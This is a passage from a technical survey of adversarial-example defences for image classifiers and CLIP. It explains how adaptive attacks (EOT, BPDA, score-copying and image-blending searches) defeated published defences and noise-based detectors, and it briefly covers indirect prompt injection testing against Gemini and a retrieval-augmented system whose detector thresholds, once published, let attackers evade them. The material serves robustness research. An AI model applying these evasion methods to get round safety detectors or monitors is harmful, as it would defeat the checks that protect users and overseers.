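If all pixels behave like this one, net progress is the share that move the right way minus the share that move the wrong way. With a single draw, 58 pixels in a hundred move the right way and 42 move the wrong way, for a net progress of 16 in a hundred. With 100 draws, the attack works almost as well as it would without noise.

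This takes the attacker 100 times as much computing per step, which is modest compared with the work of guessing a key. Adding one bit to a key doubles the attacker's work and adds almost none for the users. Doubling the noise quadruples the number of draws the attacker needs, but it also makes the defender's own images harder to classify. Carlini and colleagues point out that an enormous number of possible random choices doesn't make an attack enormously harder, because a change that works on a moderate number of them often works on the rest.

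Another ICLR defence randomly resized each image and padded it with a random border. Its designers' strongest attack used a small fixed set of these transformations and reduced accuracy to 32.8%. They called an attack over many more transformations "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues used EOT to reduce accuracy to zero, even though they counted an attack as successful only if the defence misclassified the image ten times out of ten.

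Averaging gradients over many random draws, as EOT does, removes random variation but doesn't correct an error that shifts every gradient in the same direction. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) describes a defence built on this idea, which held up better against EOT than two rival defences did. But it is designed to stop attackers who see only the model's scores. An attacker who also had the weights could presumably use the true scores instead.

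### Thirteen defences that had already faced adaptive attacks

Almost no designers ran adaptive attacks on their own defences in 2017, but about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) checked whether the defences had improved along with the tests. They chose thirteen defences from three leading conferences to represent a range of ideas, and got past all thirteen. Twelve of the thirteen teams that had designed the defences confirmed the results.

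The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 for six of the defences. The perturbation budget was about 8/255, except for Ensemble Diversity, where it was about 2.5/255.

| Defence | How it works | Accuracy in the designers' tests | Accuracy after the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-Winners-Take-All, with adversarial training | keeps only the strongest signals in each layer | 50.0% | 0.16% |
| Ensemble Diversity | combines models that make different errors | 48.4% | 0% |
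| Error-correcting codes | combines models that each answer a different yes-or-no question | 57% | under 5% |
| ME-Net | deletes random pixels and reconstructs the image | 35% | 15% |
| Mixup Inference | blends the image with randomly chosen others | about 57% | 43.9% |
| Asymmetrical Adversarial Training | checks the predicted class with a detector for that class | 30% | 11% |

The attackers didn't need any new techniques. They broke Ensemble Diversity mostly with PGD, a standard attack that the defence's designers had stopped too soon, after ten steps. Tripling the step size reduced the model's accuracy from 48% to 26%. Running 250 steps then reduced it further to 10%, and making three attempts per image reduced it to 7%. A different attack, repeated a few times, fooled the model on the remaining images.

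The Mixup Inference paper tested its defence by running several attacks, each of which failed because of the randomness, and then averaging the resulting images. Tramèr and colleagues instead averaged over the random blends at every step of the attack. This gave the attack a stable direction, and accuracy fell to 43.9%. The same model without the defence scored 42.5%, so the blending added almost no protection.

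ME-Net's original evaluation used BPDA for the reconstruction step but didn't average gradients over random choices of deleted pixels. Averaging 40 gradients per step reduced its accuracy under attack from 35% to 15%. A version with adversarial training fell from 50% to 32%, below the 40% or more that adversarial training achieves alone. The underlying network kept an accuracy of about 10% under attack even without the random step, so training on damaged images seems to have made it somewhat more robust.

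Tramèr and colleagues expected the asymmetrical defence to survive, because its design was simple and its authors had tested it sensibly. The defence accepts an image only if the detector for the predicted class gives a high enough score. The original evaluation used an attack that tried to raise the scores of all the wrong classes at once, which wasted much of its budget on detectors that the defence would not use. Tramèr and colleagues targeted one wrong class at a time and reduced the accuracy from 30% to 11%, with the threshold set to reject 5% of clean images.

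Randomness can also help an attacker directly. One of the thirteen defences sampled so erratically that it misclassified unmodified digits 5% to 10% of the time. An attacker could resubmit the same image until the defence got it wrong. Two others tried to detect attacks by adding noise to the image, as the CLIP defences do, and they also failed.

AutoAttack's creators ran it on four of the same defences, and on two of them it only partly succeeded where the hand-made attacks succeeded completely. Tramèr and colleagues argue that any fixed set of attacks will have this problem, since one can always build a weak defence that stops them. They therefore recommend designing an attack by hand for each new defence, and keeping it simple because it is hard to tell why a complicated attack has failed.

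### Warning signs

Some of the thirteen papers contained evidence against their own results. The paper on error-correcting codes reported nearly 40% accuracy when the attacker could change each pixel by half of its full range. A change that large can turn any picture solid grey, so no classifier could do better than guessing, which gives 10% accuracy with ten classes. The paper presented the curve containing this result as evidence that its defence did not mask gradients.

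Carlini and colleagues had collected such signs in their 2019 guide, from mistakes they had seen in published tests. Most of the signs are cases where a stronger attack does worse than a weaker one. When that happens, the search has failed, and the measured robust accuracy is too high. A reader should be suspicious if:

- an attack that takes one step succeeds more often than one that takes many;
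- an attack that doesn't use gradients beats one that does;
- images made against another model fool the defence more often than a direct attack does;
- random changes within the budget turn up adversarial images that the main attack missed;
- a larger budget doesn't help the attacker, or an unlimited one doesn't bring the accuracy to zero;
- doubling the number of steps still lowers the accuracy, which means the attack stopped too early;
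- an attack on a random defence fails even when the tester fixes the random numbers;
- an adaptive attack does no better than one by an uninformed attacker.

Thermometer encoding showed the third sign, because images made against a different model had reduced its accuracy to 67%, while the designers' direct attack left it at 80%. For detectors, the guide also recommends reporting how many clean images the detector rejects at each threshold, since a detector can catch every attack by rejecting every image.

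Carlini and colleagues warn against using the list to pass or fail defences. A useless defence could pass every test on it, and some of the strongest defences they knew of did not meet all of its recommendations.

### Comparing a test-time defence with its static model

Test-time defences are harder to evaluate than most because many of them run their own optimisation on every image. In *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022) attacked nine of them on CIFAR-10, eight at a budget of 8/255 and one at 2/255. They assumed an informed attacker. They also attacked each model without its defence, since a defence is useful only if the defended model does better.

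In five cases the static model was already robust, because its designers had used adversarial training. None of the five defences improved on it:

| Defence | Reported robust accuracy | Robust accuracy found by Croce and colleagues | Static model | Computing time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SODEF | 57.76% | 52.2% | 53.9% | 2× |
| Hedge Defense | 65.70% | 61.0% | 63.0% | 46× |
| Anti-adversary | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% | 8× |
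| AID-purifier | 52.65% | 43.8% | 49.3% | 40× |
| Reversal by natural supervision | 63.83% | 58.4% | 59.4% | 407× |

Later papers on CLIP used two of these, Hedge Defense and Anti-adversary, as baselines. Before classifying each image, Hedge Defense runs 20 rounds of PGD on it to increase the loss summed over all classes. Its designers reasoned that a wrongly classified image has stronger gradients, so the change should reduce the model's confidence in a wrong answer and leave a right answer mostly intact.

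The designers had mainly tested the defence on adversarial images made against the static model. Croce and colleagues repeated that test and got 65.9%, an apparent gain of about three points over the static model's 63.0%. They then made images against a less compute-intensive five-round version of the defence, using BPDA and averaging four gradients per step. Taking the worse result for each image, the full defence scored 61.0%, two points below the static model. Adding the defence to two other static models made practically no difference. The designers had tried an adaptive attack, but it didn't account for the defence's random starting point.

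Anti-adversary takes the static model's label for an image, then changes the image to make the model more confident in that label. In principle this can't correct a mistake, because it strengthens wrong answers as well as right ones. But it flattens the loss around the image, which hampers attacks that use gradients or confidence scores. Croce and colleagues therefore used RayS, an attack that sees only the final label, and measured 66.6% accuracy under attack both with and without the defence. Images made against the static model reduced both figures to 63.7%. Even an attacker who didn't know about the defence would have revealed the problem with these transferred images, but the designers left them out of the tests that produced their figure of 79.2%.

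The other four defences improved on their static models, which had robust accuracies between 0% and 7.7%. The best, which adds noise to an image and then cleans it with a second network, reached 33.7% using 176 times the computation. Its reported accuracy was 69.71%, and the lower figure came from an attack that averaged 200 gradients per step. The slowest defence took 518 times as long as its static model and scored 3.7%, against a reported 51.02%. CLIP belongs with this group because its static accuracy under AutoAttack is close to zero. A defence can therefore easily beat static CLIP, even while losing most of its reported accuracy to an informed attacker.

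Croce and colleagues also found a problem with using AutoAttack to make images against a static model and then testing them on the defence. When AutoAttack fails on an image, it returns the original, so a robust static model produces a test set made up largely of clean pictures. SODEF scored 60.9% on such a set and 52.2% when they used the failed attempts instead of the originals. Also, once AutoAttack finds a wrong label, it doesn't work to increase the model's confidence in it, so its successful images may lie only just past the point where the label changes. The first problem hardly affects CLIP, because AutoAttack fools it on almost every image. The second could matter a good deal, since a small change made by the defence may be enough to restore the correct label. This may partly explain the 56.86% that Deng and colleagues reported for FPT-Noise.

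Heavy computation mostly slows down the people who test a defence, and doesn't by itself make the defence safer. Athalye and colleagues reject any claim of robustness that depends on limiting the attacker's computation. Croce and colleagues leave open the possibility that a slow defence could still be worthwhile if it adds much more computing time for the attacker than for the defender.

### Evaluation in 2025 and 2026

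Attackers who know the defence have since become a standard part of testing outside image classification. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes how Google tested protections against instructions that attackers hide in text that a language model reads. The researchers used attacks that took the protections into account, to avoid "security through obscurity". They note that many academic evaluations still don't use such attacks.

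BPDA is still useful for breaking defences, and it can also help show that a defence isn't masking its gradients. *Keep It Real* (2025) tests defences that compress an image and reconstruct it before classification. One compression model resisted attacks that computed gradients through it but failed against attacks that used approximate gradients. Another, which produces more realistic images, kept most of its accuracy. Attacks using its true gradients were the strongest or nearly so, as expected if the model wasn't masking them, although approximate gradients sometimes did better at the large budget of 16/255.

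Gradient masking still happens by accident. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) reports that some models for voting images were so confident that the computer's limited precision rounded their gradients to zero. Changing the loss function recovered useful gradients. Attacks can also be faulty. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) found that many tests use unverified attack code or compare attacks given unequal amounts of computing. It introduces a benchmark that ranks the available implementations.

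Few defences survive attackers who know how they work, and those that do have drawbacks. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) concludes that no defence yet combines practical robustness, mathematical guarantees and the ability to work with large models.

*TriShieldRAG* (2026) examines a layered defence for language models that look up documents before they answer. The detectors in the first layer use fixed thresholds, which the researchers published in full, so reading the specification was enough for an attacker to get past them.

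## Two noise-based detectors of 2019 and how they fell

Two of the thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues got past in 2020 detect attacks by adding noise to the image, as the CLIP defences do. Their designers tested them against attackers who knew how they worked, and reported that the detectors still caught 71% and 49% of the attacks. Better attacks then got nearly every image past both.

### How the gaps between scores shift under noise

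In *The Odds are Odd*, Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019) expected the change PGD makes to an image to be fragile, because PGD fits it to that exact image. A little noise should partly undo the change and move the model's output back towards the true class, whereas the output for an untouched image should move in no particular direction. Noise did raise the probability of the true class, but usually not enough to make it the top prediction, so they used noise to detect attacks instead of repairing the image with it.

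Their measurement uses the raw scores, or logits, that a network gives each class before softmax. Let *f*ᵧ(*x*) be the score of class *y* for image *x*. If the model labels the image *y*, then for any other class *z* the gap *f*_z(*x*) − *f*ᵧ(*x*) is negative. When the defence adds noise *η*, the gap shifts by

*g*(*x*, *η*) = [*f*_z(*x* + *η*) − *f*ᵧ(*x* + *η*)] − [*f*_z(*x*) − *f*ᵧ(*x*)].

A positive shift means that the score for *z* has risen relative to the score for *y*. Because some pairs of classes are easier to confuse than others, Roth and colleagues standardised the shift for each pair by subtracting the average shift for clean images of class *y* and dividing by the standard deviation. They then averaged the result over many draws of noise. The detector flags the image if this average reaches the threshold for any class *z*.

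Suppose an attacker has changed a photograph of a dog so that the model scores "cat" at 12 and "dog" at 9 (the numbers are invented). With noise added, the average scores are 10 for "cat" and 9.5 for "dog". The dog score minus the cat score has moved from −3 to −0.5, a shift of 2.5. If clean cat pictures shift by 0.3 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.5, the standardised shift is (2.5 − 0.3) / 0.5 = 4.4. A detector with a threshold of 3 would flag this image.

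Roth and colleagues set the thresholds on a separate set of clean and attacked images. They chose the values that caught the most attacks while flagging fewer than 1% of the clean images, or fewer than 5% in their harder tests. The noise came from several distributions at several strengths, with 256 draws from each, and the detector took a majority vote among them.

The detector worked very well against attackers who didn't know about it. On CIFAR-10, at a budget of 8/255, it flagged 99.1% of attacked images and 0.2% of clean ones. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, it caught at least 99.6% of attacks on each of five networks at a budget of 2/255, with false-alarm rates between 0.3% and 1.9%. A second stage, which guessed the true class of each flagged image, raised accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 from 2.6% to 92.7% and lowered accuracy on clean images by 0.2 points.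 The same network with adversarial training reached 55.2% accuracy under attack.

They also tried an informed attacker, who averaged the loss over 100 draws of noise at every step. The detector still flagged 71.4% of the attacks, with 4.5% false alarms. The paper concluded that "even an adversary aware of the defense cannot evade our detector".

### Copying the scores of an ordinary image

Tramèr and colleagues worked out why that attacker had failed by splitting the shift into two parts:

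- the gap with noise, *f*_z(*x* + *η*) − *f*ᵧ(*x* + *η*), which is high if noise brings another class close to the winner;
- the model's confidence without noise, *f*ᵧ(*x*) − *f*_z(*x*), which is high if the winner is far ahead.

In the example these are −0.5 and 3. The detector flags an image when their sum is unusually large, and standard attacks make one part or the other too large. PGD keeps increasing the loss, so it produces images that the model classifies with far too much confidence. Attacks that look for the smallest change stop just after the label changes, so noise easily brings the true class back. Roth and colleagues' attacker knew about the noise and averaged over it, but this was the wrong objective because it makes the wrong label more stable while leaving the model overconfident.

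A better objective is to make the attacked image score like an ordinary picture of the wrong class. Tramèr and colleagues picked a clean image *x*ₜ from another class and searched within the budget for an image *x*′ that minimised

‖*f*(*x*′) − *f*(*x*ₜ)‖²,

the squared distance between the two lists of scores. In the example, the attacker might aim for 10 for "cat" and 8 for "dog", as in a typical cat picture. If noise changes these to 9.6 and 7.9, the gap shifts by 0.3, exactly the average for clean cats.

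This attack always fooled the classifier. The detector flagged 17% of the images when it used one source of noise, but only 10% when it used ten, because combining ten tests required looser thresholds to avoid more false alarms. When Tramèr and colleagues also averaged the new objective over the noise, the detector flagged none of the images, which made it less likely to flag an attacked photograph than an untouched one.

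Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran (2019), in *Are Odds Really Odd?*, had independently found nearly the same attack. For each class *t*, they computed the average scores *h*ₜ of clean images that the model assigned to it, and the average scores *h*′ₜ of the same images with noise. Their attack minimised

0.25 · ‖*f*(*x*′) − *h*ₜ‖ + 0.75 · ‖*f*(*x*′ + *η*) − *h*′ₜ‖.

They tested it on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255, using a different network and one noise strength at a time. The table shows the share of attacked images that the statistical test flagged when set to flag 5% of clean ones. Noise strength is the standard deviation on the 0 to 255 pixel scale, before pixel values are clipped to that range.

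| Noise strength | Attack that ignores the detector | Attack averaged over the noise | Attack that copies ordinary scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| about 1.3 | 55.4% | 51.8% | 0.9% |
| about 13 | 99.9% | 48.8% | 2.2% |
| about 128 | 98.4% | 69.2% | 0.0% |
| about 1,275 | 98.6% | 88.2% | 0.0% |

With a stricter limit of 1% false alarms, the detection rate at the second noise strength fell from 96.6% to 0.3%.

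Hosseini and colleagues then tried to repair the detector by replacing the statistical test with a small neural network that took all the scores, with and without noise, as input. Training it on the new attacks raised its detection rate to 62.7%, again with 5% false alarms. An attacker who added the network's loss to the attack objective reduced the detection rate to 1.7%. They next alternated between attacking the detector and retraining it for 25 rounds. The final version caught 83.1% of the original score-copying attacks but only 2.9% of attacks aimed at it.

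Hosseini and colleagues concluded that the scores of clean and attacked images are not fundamentally distinguishable, which is a broad claim to base on one small dataset and an ordinary network. Tramèr and colleagues point out that it is hard to make an adversarially trained network copy another image's scores, and they leave open how well the detector would work on such a network. For ordinary networks, though, the two teams' results support each other, because Hosseini and colleagues rebuilt the detector themselves while Tramèr and colleagues attacked the designers' released code.

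Neither version of the score-copying objective includes the detector's threshold. An attacker who can make an image look typical doesn't need to know exactly how unusual an image must be before the detector flags it.

### Adding a test of distance

Yu, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *A New Defense Against Adversarial Images*, already knew that a noise test was not enough by itself. An attacker can push an image deep into the region that the model assigns to the wrong class, where noise no longer changes the label. Researchers had broken an earlier noise-based detector in this way. Yu and colleagues therefore added a second test to catch images that had been pushed too deep. Their detector flags an image if it fails either of these:

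1. **Noise.** Add Gaussian noise and total the changes in the class probabilities. A large total is suspicious.
2. **Distance.** Run a gradient attack on the incoming image and count the steps until its label changes. A large count is suspicious.

The second test flags the images that are hardest to attack, because ordinary photographs are very easy to attack. They lie close to a decision boundary, the border where the model's label changes, even though random noise seldom pushes them across it. Yu and colleagues ran the distance test both towards a chosen class and towards any other class, with a separate threshold for each.

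They thought that an attacker would struggle to pass both tests. An image just across the boundary passes the distance test but fails the noise test, and moving it deeper to pass the noise test makes it fail the distance test. They checked this on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, using an attack designed to pass the noise test. After about 100 steps, the attacked images were as stable under noise as clean ones, but at almost the same point the distance test began to detect them.

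Yu and colleagues called the two tests "mutually exclusive", meaning that optimising for one makes the other harder to pass. They claimed only that the detector was significantly harder to evade, not that it was impossible to evade.

The detector caught at least 97.6% of attacks on ImageNet, with 5% false alarms, when the attacker was uninformed and had a budget of about 8/255. The informed attacker had a much larger budget of about 26/255, which often leaves visible marks. In the worst of six settings, the detector caught 49% of these attacks at a 20% false-alarm rate and 26% at a 10% rate. Feature Squeezing, an older detector, caught less than 1%.

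The results also seemed to confirm the conflict. When one version of the attack used small steps, the noise test caught 58.5% of the images and the test of distance towards a chosen class caught 20.5%. With larger steps, the noise test caught 6.6% and the distance test caught 72.4%.

### Why the two tests did not stop an attacker

The informed attack had tried to minimise a sum of four terms. One was meant to fool the classifier, one to make the image stable under noise, and two to bring it within a single gradient step of another label. Tramèr and colleagues doubted that gradient descent could satisfy all four at once. They suspected that the first term, the only one with its own weight, dominated the others.

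They used a much simpler method. They ran 100 steps of PGD to get an image *x*′ that the model confidently misclassified, and then considered the blends between it and the original image *x*:

*x*_α = *α* · *x*′ + (1 − *α*) · *x*.

At *α* = 0 the blend is the original image, and at *α* = 1 it is the confident adversarial image *x*′. Every blend stays within the attack budget because each pixel lies between its two end values. Tramèr and colleagues started with the halfway blend and ran the detector's two tests on it. If the blend passed the noise test but was too far from the boundary, they moved towards the original. If it was close enough to the boundary but failed the noise test, they moved towards *x*′. They kept halving the interval until a blend passed both tests, and started again with a new *x*′ if a blend failed both.

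The attack used the same budgets as the original tests. It reduced accuracy to 0% on CIFAR-10 and below 1% on ImageNet, and the detector flagged none of the attacked images.

The noise test requires an image to be at least a certain depth inside its region, and the distance test requires it to be no deeper than a certain limit. The minimum can't exceed the limit for most images, because the thresholds have to be loose enough for most clean photographs to pass both tests. Yu and colleagues had noticed that clean images pass both and called this "almost paradoxical". Their experiments showed that one kind of gradient attack kept missing the range between the minimum and the limit, and Tramèr and colleagues found that range by searching for it directly.

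Tramèr and colleagues thought the detector would probably have been stronger with standard PGD, but they didn't test it. The designers' version left out the step that keeps only the sign of the gradient, both in their attack and in the distance test itself. When a model is very confident, the raw gradient can be 100,000 times smaller than when it is unsure, so the number of raw-gradient steps is a poor measure of distance.

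The image-blending method was made for this one detector. *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* (Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues, 2021) introduced a more general way to fool a classifier and evade its detector. It works on one goal at a time, rather than adding the losses together, and adjusts the steps so that progress on one goal doesn't undo the other. It reduced four later detectors to 0% accuracy while they flagged none of the attacked images.

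Researchers still often test detectors with a combined loss. *USAD* (2026) subtracts the detector's statistic from the classifier's loss and runs PGD on the result. *Attacking the Trusted Imagination* (2026) uses a weighted sum to test a detector for models that predict future video frames before acting. As the weight on evasion grew, the attack escaped detection but stopped corrupting the predictions, and the paper concludes that the two goals "cannot both be met". That may be true of this detector, but Yu and colleagues had the same kind of evidence for their 2019 detector, which was later broken.

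### Detecting attacks is nearly as hard as resisting them

Breaking detectors one at a time does not show whether the next one will work. In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, Tramèr (2021) found a way to judge how plausible a detector's results are before anyone attacks it.

Many people had assumed that detecting an attacked image was easier than labeling it correctly, since a detector only has to refuse it. Tramèr treated a detector as a classifier that is allowed to refuse. Such a classifier is robust on an image at a budget *ε* if it labels the clean image correctly, without refusing, and either gives the right label or refuses for every change within *ε*.

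Suppose that a detector fails on a share *α* of clean images, and isn't robust at budget *ε* on a share *β*. The theorem states that one can use it to build an ordinary classifier, with no option to refuse, that fails on at most *α* of clean images and at most *β* of images attacked within *ε*/2. The classifier handles an incoming image *x̂* as follows:

1. Run the detector on *x̂*. If it gives a label, use that label.
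2. If it refuses, search all the images within *ε*/2 of *x̂* for one that the detector accepts, and use its label.
3. If there is no such image, guess.

To see why this works, let *x* be the original photograph, and suppose the detector is robust on it at *ε*. The attacker has moved it by at most *ε*/2 to get *x̂*. The search in step 2 must find something, because *x* itself is within *ε*/2 of *x̂* and the detector accepts it. If the search finds some other image *x*′ first, then *x*′ is at most *ε*/2 + *ε*/2 = *ε* from *x*. The detector correctly labels every image it accepts within that distance, so its label for *x*′ must be right.

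The attacker's budget is halved because the search needs the other half. Error-correcting codes work the same way. If a sender transmits each bit three times, so that 0 becomes 000 and 1 becomes 111, the receiver can detect up to two errors, because it takes three to turn one codeword into the other. But the receiver can correct only one error, by choosing the nearer codeword. After two errors, 000 might arrive as 110, which is closer to 111.

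Conversely, one can turn a classifier that is robust at *ε*/2 into a detector that is robust at *ε* by refusing any image within *ε*/2 of one that the classifier labels differently. This detector refuses images near a boundary, whereas the distance test of Yu and colleagues flagged images far from one. The detector also refuses every clean image on which the classifier isn't robust, so its clean accuracy can be much lower than the classifier's.

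The word "nearly" in the title refers both to the halving and to a computational problem. The new classifier has to search every image within a certain distance, and nobody knows how to do that efficiently for a neural network. The theorem therefore doesn't prove that good detectors are impossible, or that one would lead to a practical robust classifier. Tramèr argues that such a detector would still be very surprising. The construction would turn it into a robust classifier using more computation but no extra training data, and nobody knows how to make classifiers much more robust that way. Lack of data seems to limit robust classifiers more than lack of computing power does.

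A reader can apply the result to a published detector by subtracting its missed attacks, its false alarms and the model's ordinary errors from 100%. That gives a minimum for its claimed robust accuracy, which the reader can compare with the best classifier at half the budget. For the main CIFAR-10 result of Roth and colleagues, the sum is

100% − 0.9% − 0.2% − 3.8% = 95.1%

at 8/255. The best classifier that Tramèr knew of, trained without extra data, reached about 79% at 4/255. If the detector had really worked that well against every attack, it would have implied a huge advance in robust classification, which its designers never claimed.

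Tramèr applied this check to 14 published detectors, and 12 of them implied classifiers better than any known. One was reported to reach 75% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against changes twice as large as those at which the best classifier reached 30%. Another supposedly resisted changes to handwritten digits larger than the average distance between a digit and the nearest example of a different digit. Most of the 14 had been tested only against fixed attacks that ignored the detector.

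The check can expose an implausible claim, but a claim that passes may still be false. For Roth and colleagues, Tramèr used a claimed accuracy of 66%, in line with their own test with an informed attacker. Their detector passed because 66% is below 79%, although attackers had already reduced its detection rate to zero. The detector of Yu and colleagues failed narrowly, with a claim of 7% after the subtractions, against 5% for the best classifier.

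Defences with mathematical guarantees test the theory better, because no later attack can lower their guaranteed accuracy. The best guaranteed classifier on CIFAR-10 that Tramèr examined had a robust accuracy of 39% against perturbations of up to 4/255, and a guaranteed detector had 37% at 8/255. When both limits were doubled, the figures were 33% and 32%. With the methods of the time, the option to refuse an input seems to have let a defence withstand perturbations only about twice as large at similar accuracy.

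TTC and FPT-Noise check for unusual drift, but they label every image instead of rejecting some. Their accuracy can therefore be compared directly with that of a robust classifier at the same budget, without halving the budget.

Later theory examined the computational gap that Tramèr left open. Marro and Lombardi (2023), in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, proved that, if a widely believed conjecture holds, making a standard network robust on even one image is harder in the worst case than attacking it. A defence that runs an exact attack on each incoming image reverses that advantage, but running the defence is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025), in *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, proved that every learnable classification task has either a defence that withstands all attackers with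 roughly the square root of the defender's computing power, or an attack that beats all defenders with roughly the square root of the attacker's. Their defender may flag suspicious inputs, and publishes the model and the flagging rule but keeps a private string secret, which is close to the arrangement Kerckhoffs wanted. The theorem doesn't establish which outcome applies to photographs.

If detection and classification are so closely linked, making a classifier more robust should also improve the detector built on it. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) reports this improvement for two kinds of robust training. In *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection*, Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023) started from adversarial training and added the option to refuse an input. Under strong adaptive attacks on CIFAR-10,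 their method reduced a combined measure of errors and unnecessary refusals by at least 7.3% compared with earlier methods.

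## TTC: detecting attacks by how little or how much the representation moves

The 2019 detector of Roth and colleagues flagged images whose scores shifted too much under noise. TTC (Test-Time Counterattacks) flags images whose representations move too little. Xing and colleagues designed it after noticing that weak noise moved CLIP's representation of an attacked image less than that of a clean one. In June 2026, other researchers showed that strong noise moves the attacked image's representation more, and they used this reversal to build a better detector.

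### Drift and false stability

TTC measures drift relative to the length of the image's embedding. Let *f*(*x*) be the embedding that CLIP's image encoder gives an image *x*, and let *n* be noise that changes each pixel value by a random amount within a range such as −4/255 to 4/255. The drift ratio is

*τ* = ‖*f*(*x* + *n*) − *f*(*x*)‖ / ‖*f*(*x*)‖.

If an embedding has length 10 and the noise moves it by 1.5, the ratio is 0.15 (the numbers are invented). The calculation needs no labels or class names.

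Xing and colleagues measured the ratio on 100 random images from each of 16 datasets, before and after attacking them with PGD. Noise of 1/255 or 4/255 moved the attacked images less than the clean ones. They called this "false stability" and described the attacked image as trapped where the attack had put it. As the noise got stronger, drift rose steadily for clean images and disproportionately for attacked ones. TTC uses only the weak-noise result.

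Earlier results were mixed. Wu, Pan and colleagues (2021), in *Attacking Adversarial Attacks as A Defense*, found that small changes easily undo attacks, and built Hedge Defense on that finding. They worked with adversarially trained models, which may explain the difference. *Exploring the Space of Adversarial Images* (2015) reported that noise had to be considerably stronger than the attack itself for an image to lose its wrong label completely. It also found that clean images kept their labels better than attacked ones did, so which images count as stable can depend on whether one measures labels or distances.

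### The gradient-based explanation

Xing and colleagues explain false stability with an approximation that holds when the noise is small:

*f*(*x* + *n*) ≈ *f*(*x*) + *J*(*x*) · *n*.

Here *J*(*x*) is the Jacobian, the table of how much each pixel value affects each coordinate of the embedding. The drift is then about ‖*J*(*x*) · *n*‖. PGD follows a gradient computed from *J*, so they argue that it takes the image to a point where the embedding is very sensitive to changes in one direction. Only about 1/400 of the length of random noise typically lies along any one direction, because a standard CLIP input has about 150,000 pixel values. They conclude that noise moves the embedding of an attacked image less than that of a clean image, which has no such dominant direction.

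This conclusion doesn't follow. If the noise values are independent and have variance *s*², the expected squared drift is *s*² times the sum of the squares of all the entries in *J*. A stronger response in one direction adds to that sum. If a clean image's embedding responds with strength 3 in each of three perpendicular directions, the sum is 9 + 9 + 9 = 27. If the attack changes the strengths to 6, 1 and 1, the sum rises to 38, so the attacked image drifts more. False stability requires the embedding to become less responsive overall, and the argument contains no reason to expect that.

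The approximation also makes drift proportional to noise strength, so if attacked images drift less under weak noise, they should also drift less under strong noise, but they don't. In *Defending CLIP via Noise-Induced Feature Dynamics for Training-Free, Zero-shot Adversarial Robustness*, Brahma and Biswas (2026) suggest that second-order effects, which the approximation omits, matter more at larger attack budgets.

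TTC can work without a correct explanation of false stability, but a correct one would give some reason to expect untried attacks to behave the same way.

### The gate and the counterattack

TTC processes each image as follows:

1. Add random noise of up to 4/255 and compute the drift ratio.
2. If the ratio is 0.2 or more, classify the noisy image and stop.
3. If the ratio is below 0.2, run a counterattack. Starting from the same noise, use PGD to find a change *δ*, of at most 4/255 per pixel value, that makes ‖*f*(*x* + *δ*) − *f*(*x*)‖ as large as possible.
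4. Average the starting noise and the changes reached after each step, giving later steps more weight. Add the result to the original image and classify it.

The defender doesn't know the right label, so the counterattack can't aim for it. Instead, it pushes the embedding as far as it can from its original position, which the defender hopes will be an improvement. Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) object in *Contrastive Spectral Rectification* that moving the embedding away without a target distorts the content of the image.

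The weight of step *j* is

*w*ⱼ = exp(*βj*) / Σᵢ exp(*βi*),

where Xing and colleagues set *β* to 2. With two steps, the starting noise gets a weight of 1.6%, the first step 11.7% and the second 86.7%. Lowering *β* to 0.5 spreads the weight more evenly. That cost about four points of robust accuracy and gained half a point of clean accuracy.

An image that passes the gate still gets the random noise, which does little harm to clean images but gives almost no protection. TTC therefore depends on the gate to send attacked images to the counterattack.

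### Results against an uninformed attacker

Xing and colleagues tested TTC against ten-step PGD attacks on static CLIP. The table gives averages over the 16 datasets. TTE, one of the rival defences, combines CLIP's predictions for nine flipped or cropped versions of the image.

| Defence | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at 1/255 | Robust accuracy at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.51% | 2.70% | 0.09% |
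| Random noise of 4/255 | 61.61% | 3.86% | 0.06% |
| Anti-adversary | 57.35% | 12.01% | 0.53% |
| Hedge Defense | 56.62% | 13.81% | 1.19% |
| TTE | 61.79% | 33.28% | 7.79% |
| TTC, two steps | 59.75% | 39.17% | – |
| TTC, five steps | 55.99% | – | 20.63% |

At the smaller budget, TTC raised robust accuracy by 36 points and lowered clean accuracy by less than two. TTE came fairly close, but its robust accuracy had a standard deviation of about four points across runs, compared with 0.02 for TTC.

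The gains varied widely between datasets. On STL10, robust accuracy rose from 11.00% to 76.70%. On PCAM, a two-class set of tissue images, it rose from 0.08% to 52.85%, which accounts for more than three points of the average gain. But CLIP classifies only 52.02% of the clean PCAM images correctly, barely better than guessing.

Attacks at 4/255 needed a longer counterattack, which lowered accuracy on clean images further. Clean accuracy on ImageNet fell from 59.69% to 49.39% with two steps and to 34.00% with five. On OxfordPets, a set of cat and dog breeds, it fell from 87.44% to 64.70%. Because a defender doesn't know how strong the next attack will be, Xing and colleagues recommend no more than three steps.

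Larger attack budgets defeat TTC even when the attacker doesn't know about it. *ReACT-CLIP* (Malik, Aremu et al., 2026) retested TTC on 12 datasets and measured a robust accuracy of 32.35% at 1/255, 23.31% at 4/255, 9.74% at 8/255 and 5.52% at 16/255. TTC's counterattack is limited to 4/255, which is probably too small to undo an attack of 16/255.

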